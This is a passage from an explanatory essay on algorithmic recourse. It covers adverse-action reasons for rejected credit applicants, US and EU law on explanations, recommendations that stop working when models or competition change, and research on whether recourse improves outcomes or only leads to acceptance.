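| German, XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 67.3% | 31.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 65.5% | 46.8% | 56.0% | 33.1% | 27.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 41.8% | 43.3% | 31.6% | 30.6% | 24.0% |

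The usual methods did badly on the German data. With logistic regression, about three-quarters of rejected applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature, but SHAP didn't identify such a feature for any of them. Restricting SHAP to changeable features helped a great deal. On the HELOC data with XGBoost, however, the same restriction brought the share of rejected applicants given no feature that could reverse the decision within five percentage points of the lowest possible. Better reasons could hardly have helped those applicants, because the lender would have needed a better model.

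These figures somewhat overstate how misleading the notices were. A feature that does nothing by itself may still work in combination with another, so a notice naming both could have helped some applicants. Responsiveness scores avoid useless features by design, but they leave many people with no list at all. With logistic regression on the HELOC data, only 41.0% of rejected applicants would have received one.

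Naming a responsive feature may not help an applicant much unless the notice also gives the direction and size of the change needed. In a further experiment, the researchers kept exact dollar figures in the Give Me Some Credit data. Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of the SHAP-based notices, but changing income alone could have won approval in only about a fifth of those cases. One applicant who earned $4,100 a month could get the loan only by earning at least $581 less. Another, who was using 99% of her available credit, would have been approved at 66%, rejected at 55%, and approved again at any level below about 50%. A lender could prevent such results by training the model so that higher income and lower debt never count against an applicant.

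### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the principal reasons, but the lender does not have to tell her how to get approved. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may choose the reasons by any of several methods, such as picking the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark.

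Responsiveness scores therefore can't simply replace SHAP in these notices, although Cheon, Friedler and Ustun suggest that they could. If the length of an applicant's credit history was a principal reason, the lender has to list it even though she can do nothing about it. The lender also has to give its reasons when nothing she can change would alter the prediction. It could also list responsive features separately.

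In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer finance, told lenders not to use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when the listed reasons did not fit the case. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) cited the burden of compliance and left open the possibility of reissuing some of the documents. Both circulars were still on the withdrawn list in April 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

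Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the duty to give reasons survived both the withdrawal and a 2026 revision of Regulation B. The withdrawal itself removed no legal requirement because, according to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*, circulars impose none on outside parties. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a mortgage trade press column by Liput (2026), reports that the bureau issued a new circular in May 2026 with much the same message as the one from 2022. That report is unconfirmed, but the duty doesn't depend on it.

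From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and to give them a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This will help people who need to appeal, but not those whose data are accurate and who cannot change the prediction.

European law comes closer to requiring counterfactuals. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22) that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. The explanation must enable them to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Wachter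 and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right of this kind.

The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula is not enough. The court was more cautious about counterfactuals. In the wording given by Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it held that "it could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The court therefore recommends counterfactuals as one good way to explain a decision but doesn't require them in every case. It also doesn't limit them to data that she can change. A lender could satisfy the ruling by telling the 65-year-old that it would have accepted her if she had been under 60 with $60,000 in savings, which is informative but gives her no recourse.

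Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most credit scoring. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the National Law Review reports that they now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that the original date still holds. But the right applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and the rules for deciding that are among those postponed, so applicants can't safely rely on it before December 2027. Even then, it will entitle them to an explanation of the main elements of the decision, not to a way of reversing it.

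### Silence, reasons or "nothing you can do"

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun argue that any explanation can harm a person with a fixed prediction, because it suggests that she could do something about it. They propose that lenders withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators instead. Notifying developers makes sense, since only a change to the model will help her. Withholding the explanation is harder to defend, even where the law allows it, because she may need the reasons to appeal against an error or to challenge discrimination, as the same paper points out. Withholding it wouldn't stop her from wasting effort either, because she might guess at the reason and start saving anyway.

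A rejected applicant who is told only the reasons for the decision can use them to appeal, but she may draw the wrong conclusion about what to do next. Telling her plainly that no change would help is more useful for planning. She can then stop pursuing this lender and try another, just as a would-be pilot who learns about the eyesight rule at sixteen can plan for a different career.

Such a statement has to be true, because a mistake could harm the applicant. If a lender wrongly implies that saving more would help, she will still be refused the loan, though she will keep her savings. If it wrongly tells her that nothing would help, she may give up on a loan she could have had. A sample of 299 profiles is not enough evidence to tell her that. Unless the lender can prove that no route to approval exists, it should say only that it found none. It should also say that the statement applies only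 to the current model, because an update could make approval possible.

The most useful letter would give the true reasons, state that changing them would not alter the decision under the current model, and explain how to appeal and when the lender next expects to revise the model. A United States lender could add all this to a notice that already satisfies Regulation B. A lender using the XGBoost model on the HELOC data would have to send this letter to more than half of the people it rejected. That would give it a strong incentive to choose another model, but an equally strong incentive not to test whether any available change would reverse its rejections.

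## Recommendations that stop working before the applicant returns

A recommendation implies that the decision-maker will accept an applicant who makes the changes. Researchers call it valid if the applicant is then accepted. The changes often take months, and meanwhile the decision-maker may adopt a new rule, other applicants may improve, the advice may alter the data used to train the next model, or the applicant's circumstances may change. An applicant who complies and is rejected again has wasted her effort and may have passed up other options. The fairest way to measure her loss is to compare what she did with what she would have done if she had known the odds.

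### When the rule changes

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine a university applicant with an SAT score of 1200 and a GPA of 3.0. She could get in by raising her GPA to 3.6, which would bring her admission score to the threshold of 1. If this takes her a year and the university meanwhile raises the threshold to 1.02, she will need a GPA of 3.72, and the university will reject her with grades that would have been enough the year before.

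She misses by so little because the standard method looks for the easiest change that leads to acceptance, which usually ends right at the decision boundary. Any tightening then leaves her outside. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves more generally that when a model changes by some arbitrary amount, the easier of two recommendations for the same person is, in expectation, at least as likely to stop working. A harder recommendation protects an applicant only if it takes them well past the boundary, in a direction that the new model still rewards.

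A steady trend can be harder to deal with than a single change. Suppose an applicant is ten points short and gains half a point a week, so she expects to need 20 weeks. If the cutoff rises by a tenth of a point a week, she will still be two points short after 20 weeks and need 25 weeks in all. Some recourse methods are designed to withstand changes in the model, but *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that even their recommendations became more fragile over time, in proportion to the strength of the trend.

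### Ten places and a rising cutoff

When places are limited, advice can fail even if the decision-maker changes nothing. Suppose a training programme gives its ten places each year to the ten highest scorers. In the first year the tenth-highest score is 70, and the programme tells everyone it rejects to reach 70. Twelve of them do, and six of those reach 74. By the second year, the people accepted in the first have left the pool and four strong newcomers have joined.

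| Second-year applicants | Number | Score | Places they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 4 | 80 | 4 |
| Reapplicants who did more than the programme advised | 6 | 74 | 6 |
| Reapplicants who did exactly what it advised | 6 | 70 | 0 |

The cutoff is now 74, and the programme rejects six people who did exactly what it asked. Telling everyone to reach 74 would not have helped, because twelve people would have competed for the same six places. The advice can work for everyone only if at most ten people reach the old cutoff, and sixteen did.

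Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated this kind of competition over 50 rounds. They started with 100 invented applicants, and in each round they accepted the top ten and added eight to twelve newcomers. They told rejected applicants to reach the latest cutoff. They measured "recourse reliability", the share of people reaching the old cutoff whom the system then accepted. In the training programme, that share would be 50%.

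In one version of the simulation, people either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. Reliability tended to fall over time, and it was close to zero when about half or more of the rejected applicants acted in each round and at least nine newcomers arrived. In another version, people could do more or less than the advice required. The cutoff fell whenever there were fewer newcomers than places, so the advice worked, but people who followed it did more than they needed to.

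These results depend on assumptions about how applicants behave. A real university could replace most of them with figures from its own records, such as how many people reapply and how much they improve. Fonseca and colleagues suggest using such figures to tell each applicant her percentage chance of success if she makes the changes by a certain date. The training programme could have told its rejected applicants that about half of those who reached 70 would get in, and some might then sensibly have gone elsewhere.

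The problem remains when there are several decision-makers. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2026), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, used real credit records to match 200 rejected applicants with 15 simulated lenders. There were enough places for everyone, but some lenders had many and others few, so an applicant's easiest route could lead to a lender that was already full. Each match had a value that fell as the effort required of the applicant rose. The best possible matching achieved 84% of the total value that applicants would have got if each could have used her easiest route. Moving places to the lenders that applicants could most easily satisfy raised this to 100%, and a smaller reallocation raised it to 95%. But this requires a central planner who can assign borrowers and move lending capacity between banks, which ordinary loan markets don't have.

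### Advice that changes the next model

Decision-makers retrain their models on new data, which include people who followed earlier advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows how advice can stop working because people follow it. In its main example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for a software engineering job. In the company's records, successful candidates tend to have either a master's degree in the subject or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The company could therefore advise a rejected applicant to get the degree or to post code more regularly.

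Software tools can post to GitHub automatically every day. If many applicants use them, GitHub activity stops being a sign of skill, and the company's next model may give it no weight. The company would then reject people who had followed its advice to increase their activity. The degree is likely to keep its value, because studying for it teaches software engineering.

The degree helps make an applicant qualified, whereas GitHub activity is an effect of being qualified. König and colleagues call a recourse method "performatively valid" if the retrained model accepts every applicant whose changes would have got them accepted by the old model, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They prove that this holds if neither the model nor the recommendations use effects and no hidden factor influences several of the variables. A company might find these conditions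 too demanding, since leaving out GitHub activity could make its model much less accurate.

If the model does use effects, even advice to change only causes can fail. König and colleagues construct a case in which being qualified depends partly on autonomy, which the company cannot observe. Scaled to 100 people, the new data contain 80 original applicants and 20 who got a degree because the company advised it. Among the original applicants, 40 have degrees and 22 of those are qualified, or 55%, which is above the 50% chance the model requires for acceptance. The 20 returning applicants have less autonomy, which is why the company rejected them before, and only about 4 of them are qualified even with the degree. Together, 26 of the 60 people with degrees are qualified, or 43%, so the retrained model rejects all 60, including the 22 qualified applicants who never received any advice.

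Advice to change only causes is safe if either of two further conditions holds. The first is that the unobserved influences take new values for each decision, as the weather might when a psychiatric patient asks to spend a day outside. The second is that a person's new data carry the same information about those influences as her old data did. This is true, for example, when the influences add to the effects of the other features in a linear equation.

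König and colleagues also compared three recourse methods. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse aim only at acceptance, whereas improvement-focused causal recourse looks for the easiest change that would probably make the applicant qualified. They tested each method in five invented settings and one based on college admissions data, then retrained the model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, acceptance among people who complied fell by nearly 80% with both ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse. It did not fall in any setting with improvement-focused recourse.

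The contrast is so sharp partly because the researchers made effects easier to change than causes, so the two methods that aim only at acceptance always recommended changing the effect. The experiment is good evidence that such advice can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often real systems would give it. Durable advice may also be harder to follow. For example, earning a master's degree takes more work than writing a few lines of code a day.

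### The same person on a different day

Advice can fail even when the rule, the competition and the model all stay the same. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a student who fails an exam without having attended her teachers' office hours. The university advises her to attend and to retake the exam two weeks later. Her score is

office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

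where office hours count 1 if she attends and 0 if she doesn't, and the other three quantities vary around an average of zero. The pass mark is 1, and she scored 0.

An ordinary counterfactual holds everything else about her constant, so it predicts that attending would bring her to exactly 1 and that she would pass. Her ability will be the same at the retake, but her stress and sleep may differ. Based on what the university knows about her, Plečko and colleagues calculate that she has a 50% chance of passing if she attends. By the same equation, her chance is about 29% if she changes nothing, so the advice is useful but far from a guarantee. In another version they describe, students are more stressed and sleep less before a retake, and her chance is only about 14%.

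If the university also knew that her ability was one unit above average, it could give a better forecast. The paper puts her chance at 76% in that case, but the calculation counts ability once instead of twice, and the correct figure is 92%. A student who knows that she is able and had a bad week may therefore have good reason to be more confident than the university.

A lender can measure how much people's circumstances vary between applications only if it has records of the same people before and after they follow its advice. Plečko and colleagues had real records of 10,459 home-equity credit applicants but no follow-up records, so they generated those artificially. Lenders that give advice could collect real follow-up records.

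### Paying for a safety margin

An obvious remedy is to aim beyond the boundary. "Robust" recourse methods start from a set of models that might replace the present one and look for the easiest change that most of them would accept. If *M′* is a model drawn at random from that set and *p* is the chance of acceptance the applicant wants, the task is to

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*)  subject to  Pr(*M′*(*x′*) = 1) ≥ *p*

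Raising *p* can only rule out options, so the easiest one left may be harder than before but never easier. Suppose an applicant has a score of 60 and gains half a point a week. The cutoff when she returns will probably be near 70, and her uncertainty about it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Chance of acceptance she wants | Score she needs | Weeks of work |
|---|---|---|
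| 50% | 70.0 | 20 |
| 80% | 73.4 | 27 |
| 90% | 75.1 | 30 |
| 95% | 76.6 | 33 |
| 99% | 79.3 | 39 |

An applicant who wants to be nearly certain of success has to do almost twice as much work as one who accepts an even chance. The work required could be greater still, because the cutoff has more time to move during a longer preparation. If places are limited and everyone aims for a margin above the cutoff, the cutoff will rise too.

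*Let Users Decide* (Pawelczyk et al., 2022) describes the same trade-off for applicants who don't carry out advice exactly, such as someone who gets a raise of $505 instead of $500. With several leading methods, small deviations made recommendations fail up to 60% of the time. Its own method lets users set a maximum failure rate, and lower rates require larger changes. Pawelczyk et al. argue that applicants should choose the rate because they presumably know how precisely they can follow advice. The argument is weaker for changes in the model, since only the lender knows when it plans to retrain. An applicant can choose a sensible margin only if the lender gives her something like the table above.

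A lender could also make its advice look reliable by setting targets that almost nobody can reach, because reliability is measured only among people who make the changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures how many rejected applicants make the changes and reapply. In its simulation, applicants are more likely to give up after repeated failures or when the changes are large. A program learns by trial and error to set targets that enough people can reach and that should stay valid for a fixed number of rounds. The paper reports that the program balances these two goals better than existing methods.

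### Different targets for different applicants

When places are limited, a decision-maker could also give applicants different targets and advise some of them not to try. Jabbari tested this by simulating a single round in which the system accepts 40% of applicants and the people it first accepted have to compete again. When rejected applicants were told to reach the old threshold, they put in effort but hardly any more of them were accepted. Everyone already accepted had scored at least that much, so an applicant who only reached the threshold overtook nobody.

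Personalised targets achieved the highest validity but required the most effort. Jabbari defines validity as the share of all initially rejected applicants who get in, including those who receive no advice. In one set of tests, where each applicant's effort was limited to 0.75 units, personalised targets required 0.70 to 0.75 on average, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for a common target. In data on Californian incomes, raising the limit from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the validity of personalised targets from 9.6% to 51.4%, but average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. A common target achieved about the same validity there with an effort of only 0.61.

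Other applicants lose out as well. If 100 people compete for 40 places, a validity of 51.4% means that about 31 of the 60 rejected applicants get in, so about 31 of the 40 people first accepted must lose their places. The number of successful applicants stays the same, so whether the effort achieved anything depends on whether it made people better qualified or only changed their scores.

Advising some people not to try can prevent a lot of wasted effort. In one invented population, Jabbari found that selective advice cut the effort spent on failed attempts from 0.121 to 0.050 per rejected applicant, while validity fell only from 14.4% to 13.9%. But selection can be unequal. In census data, the system gave recommendations to about 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women.

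### Who should bear the loss

A lender could take on most of the risk by guaranteeing acceptance to anyone who makes the recommended changes by a stated date. Ceccon and colleagues call their recommendations guaranteed for a set period, but their guarantee is a forecast from a simulation and does not bind a lender. A binding guarantee would require the lender to accept some people its new model would reject.

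The lender might be able to afford the guarantee. Suppose 100 borrowers follow its advice and the new model would reject 20 of them. If 3 of those 20 default at a cost of £5,000 each, and the other 17 earn the lender £500 each, it loses £6,500, or £65 per guarantee. Without the guarantee, 20 people might each lose 30 weeks of work. The lender can spread its loss over many loans, which an applicant can't do. It also decides when to retrain and knows how many people it has advised. If it had to honour its advice, it would have a strong reason to recommend changes that would still count after retraining. A guarantee would still be bad for a borrower who couldn't repay.

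*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* proposes a less expensive way to share the burden. Many different models can be about equally accurate, so a lender that updates its model could choose one that honours more of its past advice. The researchers trained 100 candidate models on resampled data and kept those that performed almost equally well. If a random candidate has a 70% chance of honouring a recommendation, there is a 97% chance that at least one of three independent candidates will honour it. But the lender must use the same model for everybody, so it can't pick the best candidate for each person. Selection also won't help if the economy has changed so much that no accurate model would honour the advice.

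Guarantees are harder to justify when places are limited. The training programme has only ten places, so it can't promise one to each of the twelve people who reach 70, and each place it reserves is unavailable to newcomers. It could guarantee six places and tell the other applicants their chances, so at least nobody would work for a year under a false impression.

Some risks are reasonable for an applicant to bear, such as sleeping badly before an exam or applying during a recession, if she knew the odds when she started. But if a lender gives her a target without a date or a probability, she will naturally assume that reaching it is enough. If she reaches it after the lender has changed its model, the lender should honour the old target or compensate her for the work.

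## Recourse that leads to acceptance without improvement

A lender that honours all its recommendations will lend to some people who followed them and still cannot repay, because the changes got them accepted without making them better risks. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance from improvement. Acceptance means that the model's decision becomes favourable, while improvement means that the outcome it is meant to predict, such as repayment, becomes favourable. The paper calls acceptance without improvement "gaming". Gaming harms the lender, which loses money on the loan, and often the borrower, who is left with a debt she can't pay.

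### Cough drops at the hospital door

In König and colleagues' main example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Half of the visitors are vaccinated. Of the vaccinated, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated. Symptoms are present in 95% of infected visitors and 5% of uninfected ones. A model fitted to these data rejects everyone with symptoms and admits everyone else, vaccinated or not. Out of 1,000 visitors, it rejects about 500, of whom 475 are infected.

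The cost function assigns 0.1 to suppressing the symptoms and 0.5 to getting vaccinated, so both ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommend suppressing the symptoms, for instance with cough drops. If all 500 rejected visitors do so, the hospital admits 475 infected people, in addition to the 25 it was already admitting because they had no symptoms. The other 25 rejected visitors have a cough for some harmless reason and should have been admitted without cough drops, but the hospital can't tell them apart from the infected ones.

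People can game a model without meaning to deceive anyone. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta et al., 2026) mentions applicants who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores, but an applicant might open an extra account simply because her lender told her to. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) avoids the word "gaming" for this reason and distinguishes two extreme cases. In the compliant case, an applicant who changes her features takes on the same chance of a good outcome as people who already had those features. In the defiant case, her chance doesn't change, however sincerely she followed the advice.

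### When gaming is justified

Gaming is sometimes a reasonable response to a bad rule. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish between the features that affect a decision and the features that should affect it. They describe an African-American job-seeker who changes their name so that employers will take their CV seriously, and a woman who removes signs of her gender from an application for an academic job. Neither change makes the applicant better at the work, but the selection process is blatantly unfair, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think manipulating it may be justified, all things considered. König and colleagues agree that gaming may be acceptable when a model performs a morally questionable task.

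The job-seeker and the infected visitor both get accepted without changing the outcome that matters. But the job-seeker would have done the job well all along, so the new name corrects a mistake, while the visitor's cough drops cause one. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also mention a less clear case, a tool that gives high scores to people who smile in video interviews. Forcing a smile corrects the tool's mistake if the candidate is good, but misleads the employer if the candidate is poor.

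Decision-makers can seldom measure what they care about directly, so they rely on proxies such as smiles and symptoms. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want panels of experts and affected people to check regularly how far these proxies have drifted from what they are meant to measure. If applicants can exploit a proxy very easily, the model may be at fault. An applicant's good reason for gaming the model does not justify an employer in recommending it. If an employer knows that a new name would reverse its decision, it knows that its tool is biased and should repair it.

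### Why recourse can increase errors

Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse can do harm even when applicants really improve. A standard recommendation moves a rejected applicant only as far as the decision boundary. If the model is as accurate as possible, applicants at the boundary are equally likely to repay or default. Recourse therefore takes people about whom the lender could be fairly confident, such as someone with a 10% chance of repaying, and moves them to a 50% chance, which makes wrong decisions more common. Fokkema and colleagues define recourse as harmful when it has this effect, and they count accepting someone who defaults and rejecting someone who would have repaid as equally bad.

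Their Theorem 1 gives the size of the increase for the most accurate possible model. Let *r* be the share of all applicants who are rejected and then follow a recommendation, and let *q* be the share of these people who would have had a good outcome without it. In slightly simplified notation,

compliant case: error rate with recourse = error rate without it + *r* × (½ − *q*)

defiant case: error rate with recourse = error rate without it + *r* × (1 − 2*q*)

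Before recourse, the lender wrongly rejects the share *q* of the group who would have repaid. Afterwards it accepts everyone in the group, so its errors are the people who default. Their share is ½ in the compliant case and 1 − *q* in the defiant case, where nobody has changed. The most accurate model rejects only people with less than an even chance of repaying, so *q* is below ½ and the error rate rises in both cases. It rises by ½ − *q* in the compliant case and by twice as much, 1 − 2*q*, in the defiant case.

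Fokkema and colleagues give an example with two features and two equally large groups. People with good outcomes average +1 on both features, and people with bad outcomes average −1 on both. Within each group, each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between the features is 0.5. The most accurate rule accepts anyone whose two features sum to zero or more. An applicant with −1 on both features has about a 6.5% chance of a good outcome. The nearest accepted point is zero on both, where her chance would be 50%.

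If these are 1,000 loan applicants and every rejected one follows the recommendation, the results are as follows.

| | Accepted and repay | Accepted and default | Rejected but would have repaid | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse | 438 | 62 | 62 | 124 |
| Recourse, compliant case | 688 | 312 | 0 | 312 |
| Recourse, defiant case | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The error rate rises from about 12% to 31% if people improve and to 50% if they don't. If only half of the rejected applicants, chosen at random, follow the advice, each increase is half as large.

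### Models that are less than perfect

No real lender has the most accurate possible model, so Fokkema and colleagues look for weaker conditions. For the defiant case, their Theorem 2 requires only that at least half of the people who act on recommendations would have had a bad outcome. Any model whose rejections are mostly correct meets this condition, but a résumé filter that rejects good candidates because of their names might not. If most of the people it rejects would do the job well, accepting them by any means, including a change of name, reduces errors.

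The compliant case also depends on where people end up. If the true chance of a good outcome at those points differs from 50% by an average of ε, errors are certain to rise when the share of people who would have had a bad outcome is at least ½ + ε. For example, if the average difference is five percentage points, a rise is certain when that share is at least 55%.

Theorem 3 replaces the count of wrong decisions with a penalty that depends on how confident the model was. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is about 0.69 for a prediction of 50%, whether or not the applicant repays. If a model correctly gives a group of applicants a 10% chance of repaying, its average penalty on them is about 0.33. Recourse moves them to the boundary, where the model gives everyone a 50% chance, so the penalty more than doubles. In general, the penalty rises whenever the model had predicted these applicants'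 outcomes better than a constant guess of 50% would.

This condition is easy to meet, but it makes the result less informative about harm. The penalty at the boundary is the same whether an applicant has become five times as likely to repay or has not changed at all. It measures the lender's uncertainty, which a borrower has little reason to care about.

All three theorems assume the model stays fixed. When Fokkema and colleagues let the lender adjust its model in anticipation of recourse, they get different results, including some in which errors fall.

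### Tests on artificial and real records

Fokkema and colleagues ran experiments with ten models on each of three artificial and three real datasets. The artificial datasets are two interlocking crescents (Moons), one ring inside another (Circles) and two overlapping clouds (Gaussians). The real ones are United States census records, used to predict high incomes, and two sets of credit records, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit. On each real dataset they tried three ways of generating recommendations, for 30 combinations of model and method. The table shows error rates for a linear model and for boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. Its results for the real data are from the method of Wachter and colleagues.

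| Data | Linear model, no recourse | Linear model, recourse | Boosted trees, no recourse | Boosted trees, recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 13% | 32% | 7% | 25% |
| Circles | 52% | 36% | 18% | 27% |
| Gaussians | 14% | 35% | 14% | 35% |
| Census | 21% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| HELOC | 27% | 40% | 19% | 21% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 17% | 5% | 7% | 7% |

Errors rose for all ten models on the Moons and Gaussians datasets. On Circles, they rose for seven models, often by less than the margin of uncertainty, and did not change for two. They fell only for the linear model, whose straight boundary cuts through both rings. Moving people from the outer, unfavourable ring to this boundary put many of them inside the inner ring, where good outcomes are more likely than not.

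On the real data, average errors rose in all 30 combinations for HELOC and in 28 for the census. For Give Me Some Credit, they rose in only two and fell or stayed level in the rest. About 93% of the people in those credit records had a good outcome, so a lender that accepted everyone, as happens when everyone follows a recommendation, would be wrong about 7% of the time. Several of the models had higher error rates than that. Fokkema and colleagues caution that their estimates on this dataset vary too much to confirm that recourse reduced errors.

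The same reasoning explains some results on the census data. With naive Bayes, a simple model, the error rate rose from 18% to between 76% and 81% after recourse. About 76% of the people in those records had low incomes, so an error rate that high suggests that the recommendations got nearly everyone accepted without making anyone more likely to have a high income. The model's boundary must have been far from the 50% line. The uncertainty at an accurate boundary therefore can't explain these errors, which are better evidence against naive Bayes than against recourse.

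Nobody in these experiments followed a recommendation. For the real data, the researchers trained a second model on separate records, used it to estimate the chance of a good outcome for each recommended profile, and drew an outcome at random with that probability. This assumes the compliant case. The experiments therefore test whether recommendations lead to profiles with uncertain outcomes, and the evidence that they do is fairly convincing for two of the three real datasets. The experiments can't show how many real borrowers would default after following advice.

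### Errors and welfare

The weakest part of the argument is the step from more errors to more harm. As an illustration, suppose that 100 rejected applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying, and that the lender gains 1 from a repaid loan, loses 1 on a default and gets 0 from a rejection. A borrower gains 1 from a loan she repays but loses 3 if she defaults.

| Result for the 100 applicants | Repay | Default | Wrong decisions | Lender's total | Borrowers' total |
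|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remain rejected | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted, chance still 10% | 10 | 90 | 90 | −80 | −260 |
| Accepted, chance now 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −100 |
| Accepted, chance now 75% | 75 | 25 | 25 | +50 | 0 |
| Accepted, chance now 90% | 90 | 10 | 10 | +80 | +60 |

When recourse raises everyone's chance to 50%, wrong decisions go from 10 to 50, but the lender is no worse off and 50 people repay loans they would not otherwise have got. With these payoffs, the lender's total always equals the number of applicants who would repay a loan minus the number of wrong decisions. Counting only errors leaves out the first number, which recourse is supposed to raise. In Fokkema and colleagues' example with 1,000 applicants, the lender would make 376 both without recourse and in the compliant case.

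The defiant case is bad for everyone in the illustration. The error count and the financial results agree here, which strongly suggests that recourse does harm.

The borrowers' column gives some support to Fokkema and colleagues even in the compliant case. A default usually brings fees and debt collectors and damages the borrower's credit record for years, and she can lose the car or home that secured the loan. If a default hurts her three times as much as a repaid loan helps her, she needs a 75% chance of repaying before the loan is worth having. An applicant who has gone from a 10% chance to 50% has improved a great deal but would still be better off without the loan. The figures also leave out the effort of following the recommendation, and Fokkema and colleagues point out that including it would make recourse look worse.

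Few lenders would set their boundary at a 50% chance of repayment. If a default costs a lender nine times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at a 90% chance of repayment and should reject anyone below that. Applicants who follow the advice and reach the boundary then repay nine times out of ten, and most of them gain from the loan. Theorem 2 guarantees more errors in this case only if at least 90% of those who followed the advice would otherwise have defaulted. The argument is therefore stronger for decisions where both kinds of mistake matter equally than for cautious lending.

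Recommendations don't have to stop at the boundary either. Some methods look for typical profiles among accepted people, and robust methods add a safety margin in case the model changes. Fokkema and colleagues reply that such methods don't account for the chance of a good outcome, so any that avoid extra errors do so "by luck, but not by design". That is fair, and extra errors are hard to prevent. If 10% of the rejected applicants would have repaid, errors will rise unless recourse raises the group's average chance of repaying to at least 90%. But the row for 75% shows that a recommendation can fall well short of that and still leave the lender much better off.

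Fokkema and colleagues also argue that recourse isn't suitable for broad use unless it is beneficial nearly all the time, and that favourable exceptions don't change this. This would be a good reason not to require recourse of every decision-maker, but it is less persuasive as a reason for a lender that tracks its own results not to offer it. If the lender records how many borrowers default after following its advice, it can find out which of the five rows it is in and stop giving advice that doesn't work.

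### Recommending improvement

The most direct response is to make improvement the goal of recourse. Improvement-focused causal recourse, which König and colleagues proposed in 2022, does this in several stages.

The designer begins with a causal model that includes the real outcome as well as the features. In the hospital example, vaccination affects infection, and infection affects symptoms. Earlier causal methods modeled only how the features affect one another, so designers could use them to predict how cough drops would affect the symptoms, but not to show that cough drops would leave the infection unchanged.

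For each action *a* open to a person with data *x*, the method then estimates the chance that she will have a good outcome afterwards:

γ(*a*) = Pr(good outcome after *a*, given *x*)

If the designer knows all the causal equations, the estimate can use everything about the person, including her present symptoms. If the designer knows only which variables affect which, the estimate is an average over people who share the features that the action can't change. For example, a visitor might learn how well vaccination works for people in her postcode.

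Finally, the method picks the easiest action for which γ(*a*) reaches a chosen target, such as 95%. Only changes to causes of the outcome can raise γ, so the method never recommends treating a symptom. The action doesn't have to get the applicant accepted by the present model. König and colleagues argue that requiring acceptance would be pointless when improvement already leads to it, and would otherwise rule out an easier way to improve merely because the model would still reject the applicant.

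Applicants still want to be accepted, so the decision-maker needs a model whose predictions reflect improvement. König and colleagues prove that an ordinary model that is as accurate as possible stays accurate on average if people change only causes and no hidden factor influences several of the variables. This is enough for the version that averages over similar people, but the individual version also bases its forecast on the person's old data. When she returns, the decision-maker has to consider her old data and the action she took alongside her new data, or it may miss an improvement that it correctly predicted.

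If the model accepts anyone whose estimated chance exceeds *t*, then

chance of acceptance ≥ (γ − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

With a target of 95% and a threshold of 50%, at least 90% of the people who follow the advice will be accepted. With a target of 75%, the guarantee falls to 50%.

König and colleagues tested the method in four invented settings, two of them loosely based on real applications. In one of these, an employer predicts programming skill from education, experience and GitHub activity. The table compares ordinary counterfactuals with the individual version of improvement-focused recourse at a 95% target. A refitted model has been retrained on the same data and has similar accuracy.

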